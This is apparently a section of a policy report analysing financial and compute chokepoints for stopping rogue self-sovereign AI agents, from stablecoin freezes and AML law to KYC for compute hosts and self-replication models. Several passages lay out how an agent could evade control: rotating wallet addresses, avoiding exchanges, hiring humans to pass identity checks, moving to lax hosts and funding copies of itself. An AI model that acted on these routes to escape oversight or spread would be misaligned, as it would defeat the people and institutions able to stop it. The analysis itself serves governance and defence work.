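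Tether, which issues USDT, can replace frozen tokens as well as freeze them. Spark's *Stablecoin Blacklisting* describes a function that sets a frozen balance to zero, after which Tether can issue the same number of new tokens to the victims or the police. ICIJ's *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say* reports that Circle said it could not do this when a Wisconsin warrant ordered it to replace stolen USDC. This difference matters to victims, but an agent cannot spend frozen tokens of either kind.

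The largest test of these powers came on 29 October 2026, when hackers took about $6.3 billion from the crypto exchange Binance. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) cites a TRM Labs timeline in which Tether froze $971 million 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. Tether, however, says it froze more than $1.5 billion within 30 minutes, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026).

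| | USDT | USDC |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Tether | Circle |
| Total frozen | More than $7 billion by November 2026 | About $109 million by early 2026, then $823 million in the Binance theft |
| First freeze after the Binance theft | 37 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Usual reason for a freeze | Work with police and tracing companies | Court orders and sanctions |
| What can happen next | Tether can destroy the tokens and issue new ones | The tokens stay where they are |

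Tether's total is growing quickly and had passed $4.4 billion by April, according to yyctrader's *Tether Freezes $344M USDT in Coordination with U.S. Law Enforcement*. The earlier USDC figure comes from AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* (2026) and covers 372 addresses since the token's launch. Circle froze over seven times that amount in one evening. AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025* attributes the gap between the companies to policy, because Tether acts on its own initiative while Circle waits for a court or a sanctions authority, though Circle's speed in October suggests that it may not always wait.

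Issuers have been much slower in other cases. CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets* (2026) describes a theft from the trading platform Drift in which more than $280 million in USDC moved over roughly six hours. Range's *Onchain enforcement* found that issuers had blacklisted only 32 of 88 stablecoin addresses under US sanctions, although they often froze those within a day. A freeze can also arrive too late, because it is an ordinary transaction that takes effect only when the network processes it. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that at least 7.3% of sanctioned USDT addresses and 18.7% of sanctioned USDC addresses were already empty.

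Authorities can reduce this risk by telling the issuer before they tell the public. In April 2026, Tether acted on information from the US government and froze $344 million at two addresses. The Treasury publicly linked the addresses to Iran's central bank the next day.

### Money without an issuer

Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that can freeze them. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* reports that the thieves still held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion, after the issuers of other tokens had finished freezing funds.

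The people who run a network can sometimes freeze a coin even if it has no issuer. The Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, froze 8,426 ether there, about 2% of what the thieves kept. After a $220 million theft on the Sui blockchain in 2025, the validators froze $162 million by refusing to process transactions from two addresses. Elem and Talmon cite a survey of 166 blockchains that found working freeze functions in 16 and judged that another 19 could add one fairly easily. On the other 131, a freeze would require a larger change to the software and probably a public argument about whether to make it.

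Some stablecoins have no company behind them. A smart contract issues them to people who deposit other crypto as security. If the deposits include USDC, its issuer, Circle, could freeze those, but everyone who held the stablecoin would bear the loss, so this is a poor way to stop one agent. Privacy coins such as Monero hide the sender, recipient and amount, so investigators may not know which payment to stop.

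An agent that holds bitcoin or privacy coins gives up the steady price and wide acceptance of USDC. Many exchanges have also stopped listing privacy coins, so fewer people can pay in them. The tokens that an agent's sellers accept therefore influence which tokens it holds, and so how easily someone can freeze its money.

### Finding an address and finding a person

Tracing starts with one known address, such as the one that received stolen money. Investigators follow each transfer out of it on the public ledger, then group addresses that seem to have the same owner, as Ling and colleagues did with x402 payers. Next, they check the addresses against a list of those known to belong to exchanges and other businesses. When the money reaches an address that belongs to one of these businesses, a court can order the business to name the customer.

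This works at a large scale. Mint's *US Details $2.7 Billion Freeze After North Korea's Binance Hack* cites the tracing company Elliptic, which followed the stolen money through more than 20,000 wallets and 65,000 transactions in the first week. The Korea Times' *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil. stolen* (2026) reports that US agencies then asked crypto companies to block transactions "involving or derived from" the addresses.

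Identifying an operator requires evidence from outside the ledger, usually an exchange's customer records. Investigators also use server logs, emails and suspects' mistakes, such as posting their own address online. The FBI attributed the Bybit theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, but identifying a group abroad does not by itself bring its members to trial.

A customer file also does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. In an investigation of large exchanges, ICIJ found that accounts at Coinbase had sent more than $700,000 to an address the US Treasury linked to a launderer for the Sinaloa drug cartel.

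A self-sovereign agent might have no operator to find. Tracing its income would lead to its clients, who may not know what they hired. Tracing its first deposit could lead to the person who released it, if that person bought the tokens at an exchange. The agent's spending may be the most useful trail, because investigators who see regular payments to a hosting company's address can ask that company about the machine running the agent. If the company receives all its customers' payments at one address, it would still have to work out which customer the investigators were asking about.

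### The law at the edges of crypto

Regulators have mostly left ordinary holders alone and supervised the businesses that serve them. As Allen and colleagues recount, in 2013 FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau responsible for anti-money-laundering rules, counted exchangers and administrators of virtual currency as money transmitters, but not users. Money transmitters have to register, keep records and report suspicious activity. A person who spends tokens on goods or services is a user and has none of these duties.

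An agent that rents a server with its own income does what a "user" does under FinCEN's 2013 guidance, although FinCEN had people in mind. The host is not an "exchanger", because it accepts tokens as payment for its own service. The rules for money transmitters therefore don't cover the purchase. Sanctions law is broader and forbids any US business, including a host, from dealing with a sanctioned party.

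FinCEN's 2019 guidance places the duties of a money transmitter on a decentralized application, its owners or operators, or both, if the application accepts and transmits money for other people. This rule would cover an agent that ran an exchange service. If the agent had no owner, FinCEN could hold only the agent itself responsible, and the threat of prosecution would not deter it.

#### Mixers and Tornado Cash

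A mixer pools many people's deposits and pays them out to new addresses, which makes it hard for outsiders to match withdrawals with deposits. The 2019 guidance treats someone who provides mixing as a service as a money transmitter, but not someone who only supplies the software. Tornado Cash, a mixer made of smart contracts, did not fit clearly into either category, because its developers could not alter or switch off its main contracts.

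The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts were not property that the Treasury could block, because nobody owned or controlled them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

Prosecutors also pursued the people who built Tornado Cash. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. Storm then asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

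Sanctions reduced the use of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer that nobody could shut down. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) tracked it on three blockchains and found that activity fell after the US Treasury announced the sanctions, most sharply on Ethereum, and did not visibly recover when they ended. The mixer's contracts worked throughout, so the sanctions must have worked mainly by making people and companies afraid of the consequences of using them. A rogue agent might not fear those consequences, but the people and companies that pay or host it would.

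The appeals court's reasoning does not protect an agent's money. Tokens in a wallet are property even if it is unclear who owns them, and whoever has the key controls them. The harder legal question is whom to name in an order against an agent that has no owner.

#### Issuers, exchanges and anonymous accounts

The US GENIUS Act, signed in July 2025, requires companies that issue dollar stablecoins to hold reserves, follow anti-money-laundering rules and be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order. US exchanges may not offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin unless that issuer can also comply with such orders. The law takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. The duty to freeze applies to an address, whether a person or a program has the key. Issuers have to identify customers who buy tokens directly from them, but an agent normally receives its tokens from somebody else.

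The European Union requires crypto service companies to obtain a licence. Since the end of 2024, they have also had to send information about the payer and recipient with each transfer. If a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a self-custodial wallet, the company must assess whether the customer controls that wallet. From July 2027, EU law will forbid these companies from offering anonymous accounts or handling privacy coins for customers. An agent could not open an account in its own name under these rules, but it could still receive tokens and pay with them directly from a self-custodial wallet, which the law doesn't ban.

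The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, tells governments to license crypto companies and make them pass on customers' details for transfers above $1,000 or €1,000. A payment between two self-custodial wallets involves no such company. FATF standards are not law until a country adopts them, and countries enforce them unevenly.

All these rules depend on a program's owner needing a licensed business at some point. If an agent works for someone with an exchange account, investigators can use the rules to identify that person, but the rules do little about an agent that has no account anywhere.

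### An agent that never cashes out

An agent may not need to convert its cryptocurrency into ordinary money, because it has no living expenses and some sellers of the computing it needs accept tokens. Human criminals are usually assumed to want ordinary money in the end. In *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), for example, the FBI expected the thieves to launder the assets further and eventually convert them.

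Suppose an agent earns $50 a day in USDC from translations and spends $24 a day on model tokens and a server. It keeps $168, a week's costs, in one wallet. It has no exchange account and uses no bridge. A payment intermediary may screen its address but would find no connection to crime, and validators have no reason to single it out. Only Circle, which issues USDC, and the agent's suppliers could still stop the money.

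Circle could freeze the $168 in minutes if it had the address and a reason, but under current practice it probably would have neither. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* (2026) reports that Tether froze $2.24 billion at 4,858 addresses in twelve months, or about $461,000 per address. AMLBot's earlier figures for Circle imply an average of about $293,000. A few very large cases raise these averages, and the contracts allow a freeze of $168, but issuers and police have mostly focused on larger sums.

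If Circle did act, the agent would lose its savings but not its server, which would run until the prepaid time ended. It could generate a new address at no cost and ask its next client to pay there. With $50 arriving the next day, it would keep running. A freeze would stop it only if a bill came due before more income arrived. An agent funded by one large gift is far more vulnerable than one with regular earnings, because it might never replace the money.

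An agent that committed fraud would be more likely to have its funds frozen. Victims would report its address, tracing companies would label the address, and intermediaries that screen payments would start to decline payments involving it. Clients who noticed the label might also avoid the agent. The chokepoint therefore works best against agents that steal, which are also the agents people most want to stop. It works poorly against an ownerless agent that quietly does honest work.

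Investigators could also put pressure on the host. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, warns that people who receive tainted funds may have their own stablecoins frozen. A host with $50,000 in its wallet would be foolish to risk it for a customer who pays $24 a day. But the host can avoid this risk only if it knows the money is tainted.

Marino and Juels define crypto's exits broadly enough to include the purchase of goods and services. By that definition, the agent cashes out when it buys server time with tokens, and the host is the exit. US law does not treat the host as an exchanger, because FinCEN's definition covers trading tokens for money or other tokens, not for server time.

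### The host's electricity bill

One reply is that a host paid in tokens must still convert some of its income to dollars or euros to pay the power company, and the exchange that converts it will know the host's identity.

A GPU provider paid in cryptocurrency may need to convert only a small share of it into ordinary money. An H100 uses about 700 watts, or perhaps one kilowatt with the rest of the server and cooling. At an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs 10 cents an hour, about 4% of an hourly rent of $2.35. A data centre would probably convert far more than 4%, because it also has to pay staff, taxes, loans and the manufacturer of its GPUs. Somebody renting out a home graphics card might convert nothing for years, because their salary already covers the electricity bill.

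Converting the cryptocurrency also identifies the host rather than the agent. If a hosting company sells $50,000 of USDC a month, at most $720 of that, or 1.4%, came from the agent. The exchange sees a hosting business with a plausible income. Even if the exchange could separate out the agent's tokens, the host could still pay for electricity with money from customers who use bank cards.

The case for cutting off money is stronger when the target is the host. A bank could put the host out of business by closing its account, and an exchange could do so by refusing its tokens. Either would also cut off every agent the host served. A host that fears this has a reason to learn who its customers are and to drop those it cannot account for. Authorities can therefore use the host's need for ordinary money to put pressure on it, but they can reach the agent only if the host cooperates or closes.

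This leverage weakens as the number of hosts grows. A country could inspect all of its commercial sellers of compute for cryptocurrency if there were only ten, but it would find it much harder to supervise ten thousand people with one GPU each through their banks. Few of those people could run a large model alone, however.

### What freezing costs lawful users

Issuers sometimes freeze the wrong wallets. AMLBot reports that Circle blocked 16 business wallets because of a sealed civil lawsuit in New York. One of them was a smart contract that served as a bridge between blockchains. AMLBot concludes that a manual check would have caught the error, but nobody made one. A shared contract like this can have many owners with no connection to the dispute.

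Tether rarely reverses a freeze. EMM Legal says that Tether has unblocked only 3.6% of the addresses it ever blacklisted. COINTURK's *Tether, dondurulan USDT'lerin 1,28 milyar dolarını yeniden ihraç etti* cites a study by the analysis company BitOK, which found that Tether later released 19% of the USDT it froze on Ethereum between May 2024 and May 2025, but only 1.2% of what it froze in the following year. There has been less time to resolve the newer cases, so the real fall may be smaller. A low release rate could also mean that most freezes were justified. But owners have to prove their claim, often through police and courts in several countries, and this can take months or years. Tether's lawyers have discussed fees of up to 20% for reissuing tokens, according to a Bloomberg report that COINTURK cites.

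A frozen USDT address can also keep receiving money. BitOK found that people had sent $65.7 million to 463 wallets after Tether blacklisted them, and Tether later destroyed those tokens. A lawful business could lose its customers' payments this way before it noticed the freeze.

To stop small agents, issuers would have to act on weaker evidence than they do now. Suppose 1,000 rogue agents operate among 10 million ordinary wallets, and an automated test catches 90% of the agents while wrongly flagging one ordinary wallet in 1,000. It would flag 900 agents and about 10,000 ordinary wallets, or about 11 for every agent. Hodge had difficulty telling agents from ordinary scripts, which suggests a real test could do worse. Issuers could reduce the harm by asking flagged users for an explanation before freezing their funds, but this would also give agents time to spend the money.

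## Where the computing can be stopped

The agent that earns $50 a day from translations would stop at once if the owner of its server switched the machine off, however much money it had. Freezing its savings instead would leave the server running. Any copy elsewhere would also need a machine in a building with internet and electricity, and the operator of any of these could cut that copy off.

### From the model file to the power supply

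| Link | Who can act | What they need to know | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model repository | The company that hosts the files, or the developer that published them | Which model the agent uses | Everyone who wants to download it |
| Token seller | The seller or a reseller | The agent's account or wallet | Nobody |
| Marketplace website | The company that runs the site | The agent's account | Nobody |
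| Machine | Its owner | The job or lease | Nobody |
| Data centre | The operator | The rack, or the customer who owns the machine | That customer's other users |
| Network carrier | The internet provider | The machine's internet address | Possibly everyone who shares the connection |
| Power supply | The electricity company | The building | Everyone in the building |

A token seller can refuse the agent's next request, and a machine's owner can end a job in seconds. Their terms of service usually let them do this without a court order. A data centre or carrier would be cutting off a paying customer that may have done nothing wrong, so it is likely to want a clear breach of contract or a court order. An electricity company normally has to warn a customer before disconnecting a building, unless there is danger. The companies further down the chain are easier to find, but they act more slowly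 and their disconnections harm more bystanders.

Withdrawing a model from a public repository would do little to an agent that already has the weights, but it would matter more when the agent moved to a new machine. The new machine could otherwise download a 500 GB trillion-parameter model in about 67 minutes at one gigabit per second. Without a public source, the agent would have to store a spare copy and send it to each new machine. But anyone who has downloaded open weights can publish them again, so one repository can't remove a popular model from the internet.

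Closing a marketplace's website is also a weak measure, because customers who pay for Akash with their own wallets can do without it.

Decentralized marketplaces still run on computers in buildings that investigators can find. Akash has about 58 active providers, few enough for one investigator to contact them all in a week. Each provider needs an internet address where customers can reach it. Public registries list the organisation that holds each block of addresses, and that organisation can usually work out which of its own customers was using an address at a given time.

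Large machines are also hard to hide from the electricity company. Sixteen H100s, at about one kilowatt each with cooling, use 384 kilowatt-hours a day, more than ten ordinary homes do. A single graphics card in a bedroom is much less conspicuous, but it can't hold a large model.

Governments are starting to collect information about these buildings. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) says that the European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use. That much power can run several hundred H100s, so a host with 16 would not have to report. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) says that data centres in Malaysia will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

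Chip makers may also learn where their products are. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia will require neoclouds outside the United States to install software that can track where its processors are. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in December 2026, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. These measures would help an investigator find the host, but not identify which of its customers was a rogue agent.

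### Where customer checks came from

A host that knows its customers can hold them responsible for what they run. Banks have had to identify their customers for decades under "know your customer" (KYC) rules. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government extend the idea to companies that rent out computing. At the time, US cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before providing access to advanced AI chips.

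Under the proposal, a provider would collect a company's name, proof of incorporation and list of directors. It would identify the people who ultimately own or control the company, record their birth dates, home addresses and government identification numbers, and check these details against official registries. It would also ask what the customer wanted the computing for, watch for use that didn't fit the answer, and report high-risk customers to the government. An unclear source of funds is one warning sign that could lead the provider to demand an explanation or withdraw access.

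Egan and Heim preferred these checks to limits on chip sales because a cloud company can end a rental at any time, while an exporter cannot take back a chip or control what its buyer does with it.

In a footnote, they also imagine a rogue AI model that behaves like a computer worm and looks for more computing, perhaps to copy itself. They recommend checking that whoever obtains computing is a legitimate legal entity. An agent with only a wallet would fail this check. If somebody registered a company for the agent, the check would reveal the people behind it.

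Heim and colleagues developed the proposal further in 2024. They describe four roles for a computing provider: protecting its customers' models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers say, and cutting off those who break the rules. They compare providers to airlines, which governments require to identify passengers and sometimes to refuse them boarding.

### A threshold far above one agent

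Neither proposal would have applied to most customers. Egan and Heim wanted the checks to begin at roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of 2023. Providers would add up each customer's use over time and start the checks before the total reached that threshold. The checks would have affected only a handful of customers, all of whom could afford the paperwork.

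GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train. An agent that rented 16 H100s for $902 a day would take about 152 years to spend that much. GPUs now do more calculations per dollar, so the same training would take less time, but still decades. An agent that spent $24 a day on model tokens and a server would need more than 5,000 years to spend $50 million.

The threshold is this high because the proposal is meant to identify the few companies that might create a dangerous new capability by training a leading model, which takes a huge amount of computing in one project. An agent that uses open weights runs a model somebody else has already trained. It needs only inference, which Egan and Heim expressly left out of their scheme.

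Criminals split large payments into small ones to avoid a bank's reporting threshold, and Egan and Heim worried that AI developers would divide their training projects in the same way. A single agent wouldn't need to divide its computing, because its normal use is already far too small to trigger a check.

An agent that buys a model's output by the token, instead of renting GPUs, is even further from the scheme's reach. Heim and colleagues' definition of a computing provider excludes services that offer access to a ready-made model, although they note that regulators could extend the same roles to these services. The seller of the tokens might count as a large customer of a cloud company and have to identify itself, but it would not have to identify the agent.

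### What the law required by December 2026

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small the account, and to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models. The rule had not been finalized by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that it was partly meant to carry out.

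The rules that followed in 2026 are export controls, meant mainly to keep Chinese companies from using advanced US chips. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import a chip had generally been free to rent one in another country. As WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains, the Commerce Department had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller sent the user no goods, software or technology.

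The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to change this, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate remote access to controlled chips, but would not itself set any customer checks. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) notes that BIS would have to decide which chips, countries and customers to cover. An earlier version stalled in the Senate in 2024, and the new one had not passed there by mid-November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

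BIS then acted without waiting for the bill. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule due to take effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence when a supplier knows its chips will give a company based in China or another listed country remote access to a large amount of computing. The rule covers access through intermediaries and can apply to chips already installed abroad. Data centres that already sell such access have 90 days to obtain a licence.

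Suppliers also have to ask about a foreign data centre's customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says BIS expects the data centres to find out whether any customer belongs to a restricted group. If a data centre cannot or will not answer, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign.

This threshold is also far above the computing power one agent would use. It is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's maximum speed. The Vanguard USA equates that to about 750 H100s. Sixteen H100s are about 2% of the threshold. All 334 GPUs on Akash in the first quarter of 2026 would have come to less than half of it, even if they had all been H100s rented by one customer.

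The rule might still affect some agents indirectly. The operator of a large foreign data centre with many anonymous customers would find it hard to show a supplier that none of them was acting for a restricted company. It might drop these customers rather than lose access to new chips. A small host that buys a few second-hand GPUs would not face this pressure.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the House bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate remote access. Congress may settle the matter. Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act, which includes provisions on remote access by Chinese firms, to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed the bill. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a separate proposal from June that would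 let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. That could cover smaller customers, but only if a provider noticed suspicious activity and chose to report it.

The EU's Digital Services Act has required hosting companies since 2024 to let people report illegal content and to respond to the reports, but it doesn't make them identify everyone who rents a server. China's Cybersecurity Law has since 2017 required people to give their real names when they sign up for internet access, domain names or online publishing services, so an agent without a human identity would have trouble setting up a public website there.

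### Whether a model can pass the check

In 2025 tests by the UK AI Security Institute, AI models could rent cloud machines but struggled to pass identity checks. Those models are now more than a year old, and some checks may become easier to pass as models improve. A photograph of a passport doesn't prove that the sender has the passport, and image generators keep getting better. A live video call is harder to fake, but video generators are improving too.

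Checks that rely on records held elsewhere should last longer, because a convincing picture does not add a company to a government register or make a bank confirm that an account exists. Egan and Heim's proposal relies heavily on such registries. A thief can still pass these checks by presenting a real person's details, which will match the records.

An agent might also pay a person to open an account. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a platform where agents already hire people for tasks in the physical world. A better test for fake documents would not catch this, because the person and the documents are real. But the host would have a name to give investigators, and the person would risk being blamed for whatever the agent did.

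A provider with few customers can check each one very thoroughly. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing from banks' "enhanced due diligence", which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a customer's owners. No host could do that for someone who rents a $5-a-day server. Small customers face cheap automated checks, which are also the most vulnerable to being defeated as AI models improve.

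### What a host can see

Hosting companies learn a good deal about their customers even when they don't ask for identification. Heim and colleagues interviewed cloud companies and read their privacy policies to find out what customer information they collect. The table applies their findings to a rogue agent.

| Information | What it might show about an agent | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
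| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Who claims to be renting the machine | Often |
| Hardware ordered and hours used | A few GPUs or a small server, running day and night | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the job looks like training or inference | Partly, probably at the cost of speed |
| Load on the processors and their memory | The same, in more detail | Partly, probably at the cost of speed |
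| Code, data and model | What the agent is actually doing | Hosts normally cannot look |

Software can recognise types of work well from the technical information. Researchers at MIT collected data on more than 3,000 GPU jobs, and programs trained on these data identified with 95% accuracy which of ten kinds of AI model a job was using. Other researchers have classified jobs from their power use alone. Heim and colleagues caution that the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, in more controlled conditions than a real data centre's, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

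Even a perfect classifier would not let a host identify a rogue agent. The host could learn that a customer was running a language model for inference, but companies with customer-service chatbots and students with coding assistants do the same. A rogue agent differs in who controls it and what it is trying to do, and neither affects how much electricity a GPU uses.

Heim and colleagues judge that closing an account is "highly feasible", but that blocking a particular model, or one that behaves like a worm, is not currently possible without seeing the customer's code or data. A host can therefore stop an agent that somebody has reported to it, but has much more difficulty finding one itself.

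Sealed hardware would prevent any inspection of the code, though the host would still have its billing records. Heim and colleagues think sealing could also help regulators, because the processor could certify a fact about a job without revealing the rest. For example, a host might accept a sealed agent only if the processor certified that the code included a way for the agent's owner to shut it down. But anyone who released an agent on purpose could choose a less demanding host.

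#### Complaints from outside

Most hosts find abuse through its effects on other people. Someone who receives fraudulent emails or notices an attempted break-in can send the host the internet address and the time. The host looks up which machine was using the address and can suspend that machine without reading any code. This also works on a sealed machine, because the harmful traffic has to leave it. Hosts are used to acting on such information. Heim and colleagues note that they already use their records to detect fraud and abuse, and that several laws require them to report child sexual abuse material.

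An ordinary host could disconnect a machine that triggered firewall alerts like those in the ROME case, even though it would have no training logs to help it find the cause.

Complaints do little to stop an agent that harms nobody in particular. They also arrive after the harm, and a suspended agent with savings can rent computing power again. A shared list of suspended customers would help if customers had to identify themselves, but a customer known only by a wallet address can return under a new one.

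Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of automatic renting. An agent that was copying itself might start dozens of machines from one account within an hour, and a host could pause the account until someone explained the rentals. But many ordinary companies use software that rents machines whenever their websites get busy, and an agent that rented one small server a month would not stand out.

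### What checks would cost everyone else

To catch a single agent, governments would have to lower the threshold far enough to cover almost anyone who rents a GPU. Universal checks can be expensive, as they have been in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States. The rules also achieved little until regulators enforced them. US banks largely ignored a duty to report large cash transactions from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000.

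The cost would fall most heavily on small hosts, since a large cloud company can spread the cost of a compliance department over thousands of customers. The average lease on Akash brings in about $4.80 a day, so an illustrative $5 check would take more than the first day's revenue. Someone who rents out a graphics card at home would also have to store copies of strangers' passports, and would probably protect them badly.

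A marketplace could reduce this burden by checking each customer once and giving them a digital credential that every provider accepted, so providers would never see the customer's passport. But someone would have to issue the credentials and decide who to refuse, and many people chose these marketplaces to avoid that kind of gatekeeper.

Customers would lose some privacy. Heim and colleagues argue that their scheme raises few privacy problems because it concerns a small number of companies, and data protection laws mainly protect individuals. That argument would not work for a scheme that covered every student, hobbyist and independent researcher. Some customers have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a journalist who uses a model to analyse leaked documents. Others may lack identity documents that a foreign company's software recognises.

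A host could require a financial guarantee instead of identification. Qu and colleagues suggest that the law could require a self-sovereign agent to post a bond or carry insurance to compensate anyone it harmed. This would preserve anonymity and give the agent a reason to avoid causing harm, if the possible loss affected its decisions. But most students could not afford a bond large enough to cover a serious fraud, so the requirement would exclude them too.

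### Moving to a laxer host

The usual objection to customer checks is that rogue agents would move to hosts that don't apply them. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because customers could otherwise move to countries with weaker oversight.

However, moving can raise an agent's costs, because hosts can charge more if only a few of them accept anonymous customers. An agent that spends $24 a day could survive until its costs slightly more than doubled if it earned $50 a day, but only until they rose by 25% if it earned $30. Checks would therefore eliminate the agents that were barely covering their costs and leave the most profitable ones, which may include successful thieves.

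A smaller supply also makes each refusal more effective. An agent with 50 willing hosts can replace one in minutes, but an agent with only two may lose one and find that the other has no free GPUs, especially when chips are as scarce as they were in early 2026. Investigators would also have fewer companies to watch.

Governments can pressure the remaining hosts through their suppliers. Nvidia has said it will not sell chips to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit. Nvidia could in principle set a similar limit on renting to unidentified customers. Egan and Heim point to a precedent in banking, where the Financial Action Task Force lists countries with weak safeguards and asks its members to take extra care with customers from those countries.

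This pressure works best on hosts that need new data-centre GPUs and poorly on someone with an old server or a gaming computer. An agent that runs its own large model needs a host with data-centre GPUs, but one that buys tokens can run its framework on the older or consumer hardware. Checks on GPU rental would therefore push agents towards token sellers. Unless those sellers also identified their customers, an agent could carry on with a rented server that costs a few dollars a day.

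## How long and how far such agents could spread

An agent that runs on one server lasts only as long as its host lets it. If it can start copies elsewhere first, its survival depends on how fast copies appear and how fast they stop. Qu and colleagues call all the copies descended from one agent a lineage, and argue that a lineage can persist in practice once this condition holds:

new working copies per day > copies taken down per day

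Only working copies count towards the left-hand side, which excludes any that fail to load their model or run out of money before their first job.

### Births and removals

The condition compares two averages, which are a poor guide to what happens to a lineage with only a few members. Biologists use birth-and-death models for small populations, and the same mathematics applies here. The rates below are illustrative, not estimates for real agents.

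Suppose each copy starts new ones at an average rate of 0.10 a day and stops, for any reason, at a rate of 0.08 a day. The number of running copies then grows by about 2% a day on average and doubles in about 35 days (ln 2 ÷ 0.02). Starting from a single agent, there would be about 1,480 copies on average after a year.

Most lineages would never get that far. The first thing to happen to a lone agent is either removal, with probability 0.08 ÷ 0.18 = 4/9, or a successful copy, with probability 5/9. After a copy, the lineage dies out only if both branches do. The chance of dying out, q, therefore satisfies:

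q = 4/9 + 5/9 × q²

When births outpace removals, the solution that applies is q = 0.8, meaning that four in five lineages die out, most of them early. A surviving lineage has about 7,400 copies after a year.

A person who releases ten agents is much more likely to create a lasting lineage than a person who releases one. If each agent's lineage has a 0.8 probability of dying out, independently of the others, the probability that all ten die out is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11.

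A lineage that fails the condition will eventually die out, but this may take months. If the two rates were reversed, with 0.08 births and 0.10 removals, ten copies would have an even chance of lasting 67 days. A thousand copies would have an even chance of lasting 283 days, long enough to defraud many people.

### What a new copy costs

An agent that pays its own way can copy itself only with money left over after its running costs. Qu and colleagues describe it as reproducing once its savings exceed a replication budget. Its birth rate therefore has an upper limit:

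births per day ≤ (daily income − daily running costs) ÷ cost of a new working copy

The translation agent earns $50 a day and spends $24, which leaves $26. If a new copy costs $260 ($168 for its first week and $92 to rent and set up a server), the agent can afford one every ten days, which is the 0.10 a day in the example. If its income fell by about 10%, to $44.80, it could afford only 0.08 copies a day, and growth would stop.

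Copies that do the same work also compete for customers. If all the translation jobs open to such agents paid a total of $5,000 a day, the average daily income per copy would fall to $44.80 at about 112 copies. The lineage would level off there, even if more hosts were willing to run it, unless some copies found other work.

Copying is much more expensive for an agent that runs a large model privately. Renting 16 H100s costs $902 a day, or $6,314 a week. To start one copy every ten days with a week's rent, the agent would need to earn $631 a day beyond its own rent, or more than $1,500 a day in total.

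Gifts and theft remove this limit for a time. An agent that stole $26,000 could pay for 100 copies at once without a steady income, and each copy would have a week to find work before its money ran out.

### Whether models can complete a copy

Failed attempts raise the cost of a successful copy, so a lineage's growth also depends on how reliably a model can copy itself. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, setting up on new computers and staying there for long periods. Five leading models succeeded at many of its 86 tasks, but the researchers concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time. An agent built on open weights doesn't need to get the weights out, because they are already available to download.

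The UK AI Security Institute covered self-replication again in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, success rates on the institute's self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute still thought models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real-world conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. It had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

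The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise found that models could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing identity checks at cloud companies. Those checks are less of an obstacle to an agent whose host doesn't require them. Both assessments predate most of the models released in 2026.

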